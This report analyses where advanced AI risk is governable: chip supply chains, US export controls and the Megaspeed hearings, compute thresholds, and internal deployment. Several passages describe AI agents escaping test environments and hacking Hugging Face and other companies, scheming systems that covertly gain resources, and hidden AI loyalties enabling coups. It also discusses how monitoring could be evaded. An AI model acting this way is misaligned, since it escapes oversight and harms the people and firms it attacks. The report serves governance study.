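# Where advanced AI risk is most governable: development, commercial incentives and political institutions

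## What makes a stage of AI development governable?

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and technical controls that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. One branch deals with advanced AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse, loss of human control or extreme concentration of power. These systems are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building and using a frontier model involves a chain of stages, from making the chips to answering users' questions. A stage is a control point if an identifiable actor can make a decision there that changes the risk. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which control points deserve the most effort. Some want restraint early, before a dangerous model exists. Others would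 leave development alone and govern use, and a third group thinks heavy rules at any stage would do more harm than good.

### From chips to users

Frontier models run on specialised chips made by very few firms. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. These figures come from *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law and AI. The firms decide what to build and whom to supply, subject to government controls on which chips may cross a border. Most of the chips end up in data centres, many of which belong to cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These providers decide who may rent their machines and can cut a customer off at once.

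Training turns computing power and data into a model, which is a network of simple processing units. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and software adjusts them each time the model makes a mistake in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main phase, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with smaller datasets and with rewards for good answers. The developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for instance) chooses the data, the scale and when to stop and test. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per use, and anyone with a copy of the weights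 and suitable hardware can do it.

A new model's first users are usually the company's own staff. When a company uses its model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, this is called internal deployment. Executives and research managers decide who gets access, for what work and under what restrictions. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about this stage.

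The company also decides whether and how to release the model. It can offer the model through a website or a programming interface, which keeps the weights on machines it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. After release, the number of people who decide how the model is used grows quickly. Other firms build products on the model, often adding "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and pursue a goal over many steps as an AI agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, explains that the Act splits duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it and the organisation that deploys that system. Users then choose what to ask the system to do.

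When something goes wrong, several of these actors share responsibility for responding. The developer can patch or withdraw a model that it hosts, a victim can disconnect its systems, and a public authority can investigate if it hears of the incident. The stages do not always follow in order, because developers keep retraining and updating models that are already in use.

### Three routes to harm

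Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital network or designing a pathogen. It becomes possible when the wrong person gains access, usually once the model is released. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a thief can copy the weights before any release. They also pointed out that running a frontier model costs less than training one, so many more people can afford to misuse one than to build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

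Loss of control can begin earlier, with no outsider involved. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines this as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel, 40 experts convened by the UN General Assembly, wrote after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the incident combined three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Goals and capability come largely from training, while the environment depends on how a company sets up its tests and internal use. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks,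 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

These events make an earlier judgement out of date. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The summer's incident did not reach that point, because people stopped it. The UN panel declines to predict a severe case or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable.

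AI could enable an extreme concentration of power without being released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a next-generation system and begin to use it for their own ends. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a research report, adds heads of state and military officials as likely culprits and names three mechanisms: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup. Someone would have to plant hidden loyalties during development, whereas exclusive access comes with internal deployment and fades as others obtain comparable models.

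A rule that takes effect only at release would catch much misuse, but it would come too late for an agent that escapes during testing and would miss a small group that never intends to release its model. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals, but it leaves the few people inside with a capability that nobody else has.

### Seven tests of a control point

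US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. LawAI objects that the single label "AI legislation" hides what each bill is for. Its primer examines any measure by the harm it addresses, the design considerations that should shape it, and the actor it targets. It distinguishes six kinds of harm (disinformation, bias, privacy and surveillance, economic harm, security threats, and psychological harm) and seven sets of actors (chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms, and end users).

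Advanced AI risk fits this scheme imperfectly. Most of it falls under security threats, while concentration of power appears mainly as a side effect to weigh when designing a rule. Internal deployment has no separate category, because the primer sorts by actor and the developer is the actor both before and after release. The design considerations still apply well to advanced AI. *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives a shorter list. It says a good target is one that regulators can measure, that they can influence, and that bears on what makes AI dangerous. Combining the two lists gives seven tests.

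| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Can a regulator name everyone who takes this decision? |
| Visible activity | Can an outsider detect the activity and measure it? |
| Close link to the risk | Does changing the decision change the danger itself, or only something that tends to accompany it? |
| Early action | Does the decision come before the harm? |
| Enforceable decision | Does an authority have the legal power, the expertise and a penalty that matters? |
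| Reversibility | Can someone undo the step if it proves to be a mistake? |
| Tolerable cost | How much useful work, privacy and competition does the control sacrifice? |

On enforcement, LawAI cites a finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, and infers that money spent on monitoring may achieve more than higher fines. Reversibility applies to companies' decisions as well as governments'. A company that postpones a release can go ahead a month later, but it cannot recall model weights once it has published them.

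### Why the tests conflict

Chips score very well on number of actors and on visibility. They are physical objects, each can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place that uses a lot of electricity. Their link to harm is much weaker. CeSIA notes that models for biology or for writing code often need far less computing power than general language models, so a dangerous specialised model could stay below any compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which legal duties begin). The link also changes over time as models become more efficient. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms the older and far larger Falcon 180B. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, which a count of pre-training operations leaves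 out.

Rules that apply closer to the user can be more precise but are harder to enforce. A hospital or bank that deploys a model knows what the model is for, and a regulator can write a rule about that use and check the results. LawAI states that upstream measures are generally blunter; a chip restriction, for example, burdens medical research as much as weapons development. But there are millions of users, some anonymous or abroad, and penalties on them come only after the damage is done.

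This trade-off reflects a disagreement about whether danger lies in a model or in how it is used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom LawAI quotes, hold that "AI safety is not a model property", because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. A persuasive email, for example, can be used for marketing or for fraud. Anderljung and colleagues agree that context matters but still want rules across the whole life of a model. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer noticing, and that the criminals and hostile governments who would exploit them are the least likely to obey a rule on use. The argument from context is strong for fraudulent emails, where the harm depends almost entirely on use. Earlier rules are easier to justify for a capability that one determined group could use to cripple a power grid, because regulators who waited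 to see how it was used would not act until the attack.

A handful of large firms is easy to supervise, as LawAI notes, but LawAI also cites legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries lobby effectively and capture their regulators. An official who can switch off a company's computing power can also do so for political reasons. A measure that makes misuse easier to police may therefore worsen the concentration of power.

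Legal responsibility can also fall on parties with little practical control over the risk. Tort lawyers would place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, who may be unable to do it.

### Where existing rules concentrate

Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative have tried to measure which stages of AI development governments and standard-setters write about. *The MIT AI Governance Map* uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents from AGORA, an archive that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. In the pilot, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes, the team compared five models with six human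 reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950. An April 2026 update added more documents and the six stages of an OECD framework, which run from planning and design to operation and monitoring.

The documents mention risks most often at the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage, rather than during data collection and processing. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative interpret this as a preference for later controls over early intervention. They also found that risks specific to frontier AI receive little coverage or appear at only a few stages, and that the centralisation of power is among the subjects that the fewest documents address.

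The result is suggestive at best. The classifier was chosen using only six documents, a systematic validation is still under way, and most of the texts are American. Counting mentions also gives a voluntary standard the same weight as a binding law. The researchers recommend more attention to the data stage, but this may help with bias and privacy more than with advanced AI risk. CeSIA judges that data strongly shapes what a model can do but is hard to measure and harder to control, since anyone can copy it.

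### One dangerous model, stage by stage

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that turns out to be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. The chip maker and the export-control office are the first to deal with the project. They could deny the company its chips, but they cannot know what the model will learn, and a refusal would also block every harmless use. If the buyer is a reputable domestic firm, they have no reason to refuse.

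The cloud provider sees more, including who the customer is and how large the training run has become. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews work by Lennart Heim and colleagues, who argue that such providers can secure systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. This provider could protect the weights from theft and stop the run on a regulator's order, but it could not tell from its usage meters that the model was learning to hack.

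The developer is the first actor that can find out whether a model has dangerous hacking skills. Filtering attack code from the training data would help a little, but skill at finding flaws develops from ordinary programming skill, which is what customers pay for. Testing during training is more promising, provided the tests measure the relevant skills. If they reveal the danger, the company can halt development, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or tighten security before going further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that this stage is especially important for agents because basic design choices become fixed during it, and the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink substantially after deployment.

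Once staff begin to use the model, harm can happen by all three routes. A spy may steal the weights, an agent may break out of its test environment, and a few insiders have a cyberweapon that no outsider knows about. The company can still prevent nearly all of this harm because there are few copies of the model and it controls them all. It can isolate the machines, limit and log access, and keep the model in-house for as long as it likes. A government can do little unless the company shows it what is happening inside, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

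The way a company releases a model determines which controls remain possible. If the company hosts the model, it can screen requests, close accounts and withdraw the service. It could also give the maintainers of important software early access, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. LawAI favours measures like this, which strengthen defence rather than restrict offence, wherever they are feasible. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

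Firms that build on a hosted model can restrict the tools it can use and report suspicious customers. Online platforms are a weaker check on software attacks than on biological weapons, because a weapon maker has to buy ingredients from someone, while a software attacker needs little more than an internet connection. Police and courts can punish attackers if they can identify them. After an attack on a hospital, for example, the developer of a hosted model can shut off the attacker's account within minutes and search its logs for other victims. If the attacker used a stolen or downloaded copy, the developer has no account to shut off, and the response falls to the hospital's own engineers and whoever can patch the software in time.

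## How much control do chips and large training runs give?

Governments can count chips far more easily than code or data, which cost almost nothing to copy. So a government that knows where the advanced chips are has a rough idea of who could train a frontier model, even if it knows nothing about the model itself. Proposals to govern AI through hardware rely on this, and most target large training runs.

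### The supply chain

Several steps in chipmaking depend on very few firms. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use very short-wavelength light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data can reach it fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main suppliers. Other manufacturers build the processors into servers, and data-centre operators wire the servers into clusters.

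Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. A few factories make virtually all new chips, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Chips already in use are still fairly easy to find, because the vast majority, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. But Barnett warns that the absolute number of missing chips can matter more than the share. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run.

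The United States can influence this chain even where the factories are abroad, because its foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing access to that technology.

### US controls on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips may go where. A seller applies for a licence, and officials either weigh the application case by case or start from a presumption of denial. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. It can formally notify a seller, through an "is informed" letter, that sales to a particular customer now need a licence.

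The United States first restricted AI chips for China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. President Trump loosened them after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered case by case applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor. A 25 per cent tariff applies to eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

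Far fewer chips may have arrived than these approvals suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced, without giving a reason, that these shipments had stopped. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese and American policy both currently limit the flow of these chips.

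A licensing system's strictness also depends on the officials who run it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

A Chinese company can avoid import restrictions by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,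 such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common American benchmark for a frontier training run. Chinese firms can therefore still rent enough computing power for ordinary business without a licence, but not enough to pre-train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful.

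The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. The cancellation also removes the export category that the plan had created for model weights.

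These controls affect who can build a frontier model far more than how they build it. They can delay a Chinese rival, but they don't restrict a US company that trains a dangerous model at home. They also give China a reason to develop its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the supply chain will have fewer of the bottlenecks that make control possible.

### Checking customers, locations and workloads

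A licence works only if someone notices when the chips go elsewhere. The oldest way to detect this is to check the customer. Under the November rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories must investigate who directly or indirectly owns the companies they deal with, but a customer can hide behind a chain of shell companies. Data centres that supplied large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future supplies.

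Location verification checks where a chip is. One method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres apart, takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip's answer arrives within three milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, or a different machine could reply in its place.

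Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses signal delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, must use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). This is a supplier's condition rather than a law, and it depends on operators running the software. A smuggler would not run it, but if Nvidia never received data from a batch of chips, it would have a reason to investigate.

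The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. In November 2026 senators were considering including it in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to defend. Feasibility does not settle how much tracking would help, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, treats cost-effectiveness separately from technical viability.

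Workload monitoring, the least developed of these tools, would let an inspector determine whether a cluster was training a model or only running one. Training creates heavy traffic across the whole cluster because thousands of chips repeatedly combine their results to update a shared set of weights, while during inference small groups of chips answer separate requests and exchange little data with other groups. An inspector could therefore measure the traffic to detect training, or the network equipment could limit it to hinder training. In a stricter version, the operator would record what the chips had computed, and an inspector would repeat a sample of the work to check the record.

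This remains a research proposal. Barnett expects people to look for ways to fool such monitoring, and points out that even the suspicion of cheating could ruin an agreement between rival states. Current training methods add another difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task and then learns from the scores, so the chips spend much of their time doing inference. If states did not trust the monitors, they could demand to see every workload in full. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off. That would be convincing, but it would also stop the chips from doing any useful work.

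### The Megaspeed hearings

In early December 2026, Congress examined whether Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, despite the existing controls. Megaspeed had bought the chips from Nvidia and has denied wrongdoing.

Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia maintains that it did so voluntarily and had received no "is informed" letter (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, some seventeen months after Nvidia's block. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies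 to Entity List*, 2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang conceded nothing about Megaspeed and defended his earlier denials as his honest belief. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors, which he denied. Megaspeed's involvement in smuggling was still an allegation when he testified, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) had concluded on 1 December that public records did not establish illegal diversion to China.

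The testimony is more useful as evidence about enforcement than about guilt. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspecting its data centres, where staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. According to the House committee's Republican majority, two days earlier he could not explain why the sales had stopped, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Nvidia's records may well contain the answers, but the fact that chips can be counted helps enforcement only if someone counts them.

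Nvidia's defence is based on what it knew, which also matters under US export law. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself simply by not asking. But the government may have had information that it did not share. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. The Republican chairman of the Senate committee, Tim Scott, demanded a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. His committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

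For seventeen months, the main thing keeping Nvidia's chips from Megaspeed was Nvidia's own decision, and the Entity List did not stop any other supplier from selling to the company. Supporters of location checks can fairly cite this as evidence that paperwork is too slow. But it does not show that export controls have failed, because only a large leak can support frontier training. A few hundred smuggled chips can run many copies of an existing model but are too few to train a new frontier model.

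### What a compute threshold does

Even with a complete register of chips, a government would have to decide which training runs to scrutinise. A compute threshold selects runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal places, used to train a model. About 16,000 H200s running for six months at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a tenth as many chips in the same time.

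The European Union uses the lower figure. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the label to models trained with less compute.

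In the United States, a threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires developers of models above the threshold to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. None of these rules forbids training above a threshold. Barnett proposes an international agreement that would, and its threshold would have to be much more reliable than one that only triggers disclosure requirements.

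*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to prefer compute to other measures. Every developer needs it, and models generally become more capable with more of it. A developer can estimate how much a model will need before training begins, and others can verify the amount afterwards. Because large runs cost so much, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. By contrast, a regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, also finds compute considerably more suitable than other metrics as an initial filter.

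However, training compute only roughly predicts how dangerous a model is. More compute steadily lowers a model's error in predicting text, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a car crashes.

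A threshold also covers some models that pose little danger. A developer may spend heavily on a model that turns out mediocre or has strong safeguards, and still face the full set of duties. This becomes more common as budgets grow, because a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that pace a typical run becomes ten times larger in about eighteen months.

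Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models. These include specialised models that need little compute and powerful open-weight models that a small team has adapted for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Coverage also depends on which compute the law counts. There is no agreed standard, and the usual estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which makes its threshold harder to avoid but the total harder to calculate.

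For these reasons, even supporters of a threshold do not want it to decide how a developer must make a model safe. Both papers recommend using it to pick out models for closer examination, and updating the number regularly. Under this approach, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because that model may not be examined.

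### How quickly a threshold decays

Misses become more likely over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
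| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The slowest rate comes from research cited by Pistillo and colleagues, in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. Barnett takes the range of 3 to 60 from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher and a 2026 analysis by Ho. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study, which is close to the bottom of the range, examined how much compute models needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. Scher's estimate, at the top, examined the resources later models needed to match the capabilities of earlier ones. Later developers can benefit from better data, better post-training and the output of stronger models,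 so matching a capability can take far fewer resources than reaching it first.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a regulator who wants to keep catching the capabilities that now take 10^26 FLOP has about two years before the US threshold must drop to roughly where the EU's is today. Legislators can work at that speed. If it falls 60-fold a year, the threshold must drop that far within seven months, and few legislatures could keep up unless they let an agency change the number.

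The fastest rate, a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, probably could not last. Two years of it would bring today's frontier capabilities down to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about the scale at which GPT-3 was learning arithmetic. But slower rates would also weaken control eventually. A good consumer graphics card running for a year might perform 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Leaving aside the card's limited memory, capabilities that now take 10^26 FLOP would come within its reach in a little under ten years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, and in about two and a half years if it fell 60-fold. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably be infeasible by that point.

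The simplest response is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. This works for a while, but each reduction brings in more developers and smaller clusters, which loses part of the advantage of regulating only a few large firms. Barnett would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, arguing that few people can advance the frontier and that governments could interview them regularly about their work. This would slow the efficiency gains that weaken the threshold, but it would require supervising scientific ideas, which are much harder to inspect than data centres. It would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

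A more modest defence of thresholds accepts that the control they give is temporary. The capabilities that most worry governments usually appear first in the largest training runs, so a threshold can alert a regulator to a new model before cheaper copies exist. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that society could use the interval to study such capabilities and prepare defences. On this view, a threshold succeeds if people use that time well, even though models trained below it later have the same capability.

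### Why training is easier to restrict than inference

Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. Training must process an enormous amount of data in a reasonable time, and all the chips must update the same weights. Running the model only requires enough memory to hold the finished weights and enough speed to produce an answer. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, slightly less than the combined memory of eight H200 chips, which fit in one server.

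Training a frontier model is therefore hard to conceal, but someone could run a stolen one in an office. The November rule lets a data centre devote about 760 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. That is far too few for frontier training, but enough to run about 95 copies of a one-terabyte model, each answering many requests. The rule does more to protect US developers' lead in training than to prevent anyone from using an existing model.

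In total, inference for a popular service can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training did, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. A government could easily find and close such a service. But a few copies of a model may be enough for a cyberattack, and a group that needs only one server would be hard to find. To prevent such attacks, the government would have to monitor even small clusters, which would affect many more businesses and universities. Advocates of control through hardware therefore want it to apply before a dangerous model exists.

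### Distributed training and inference scaling

Developers might escape such control through distributed training, which spreads a training run over many sites. Each site works on its own share of the data and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the sites do not need the very fast connections of a single large cluster. If the method works well enough, each site could stay below the size that attracts monitoring.

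Distributed training would not reduce the total computation needed. At 40 per cent of peak speed and with no loss from slow connections, a 10^26 run would take six months on 21 sites with 760 H200s each, or about 16,000 chips in total. Someone would still have to buy those chips, and a government that tracks sales could notice. Distributed training is therefore most dangerous when combined with smuggling, or with better algorithms that reduce the number of sites.

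Governments could also target this method directly. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since training a large model requires a lot of it. Governments could also reduce the permitted size of those clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies search for them. However, skilled opponents might disguise the traffic, and lower limits would bring more harmless users under supervision. The November export rule already counts data centres that share workloads as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings, as Morrison Foerster explains. But the authorities must first discover that the sites are linked.

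Inference scaling is a harder problem because it needs no large training run. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or try many approaches and keep the best, and so solve tasks it would fail if it answered quickly. Two users of the same model can therefore have very different capabilities depending on how much compute they use, but a threshold based on training compute does not distinguish between them.

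Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may also require large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. That holds if a model needs thousands of chips to design a weapon or find a critical software flaw, but not if a few servers can do the same work, either because the model is more efficient or because an attacker can let them run for months.

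## What can be governed inside a company before a model is released?

Chip records can show a government how much computing power a company has, but not what the company does with a model after training it. The company's own staff may be the only people using the model for weeks or months. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that policymakers were concentrating on release and that internal deployment had hardly any governance of its own.

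### Why release can be too late

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and plans to sell it in June. In February, its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. A safety review in May can still stop the sale, but by then the engineers have used the model for three months to develop its successor. This use of AI systems to build better AI systems is called automated AI research. When each model helps build a more capable one, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement.

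An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Apollo's researchers prioritise two resulting dangers. The first is loss of control through a "scheming" system, which covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. If staff used such a system to automate research or replace safety researchers, it could gain access to more and more of the company's resources while appearing to do its job. The second is a concentration of power that nobody outside the company notices. A company whose models rapidly improved one another could become far more powerful than the public or the government realised, and democratic institutions might be too weak to respond by the time they found out.

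A release rule might never apply to a model that can do the work of AI researchers. They are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so such a model may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Apollo's researchers expect that companies may increasingly hold back their best systems for this reason.

Lawmakers may be able to build on existing rules and proposals. The researchers examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a court could read "deploy" to include internal use, and a few definitions mention internal use explicitly. Regulators of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides also restrict what a laboratory may do long before anything reaches a customer.

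Apollo's proposal combines several safeguards, since each will have gaps that another may cover. The company would test a system for scheming before staff could use it, and would decide who may use it and for what. An internal team and an oversight board would supervise that use. The company would give selected staff and government agencies a description of the system's abilities and safeguards before deploying it internally, and would prepare emergency plans with the government. The tests, access rules and board all leave the company supervising itself. Sharing documents with a government brings in an outside body that could object, but Apollo addresses its recommendations to companies and suggests that governments might offer energy or better security in return for openness.

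Some company policies already apply before release. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. If a model has "Critical" capability, it requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

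### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

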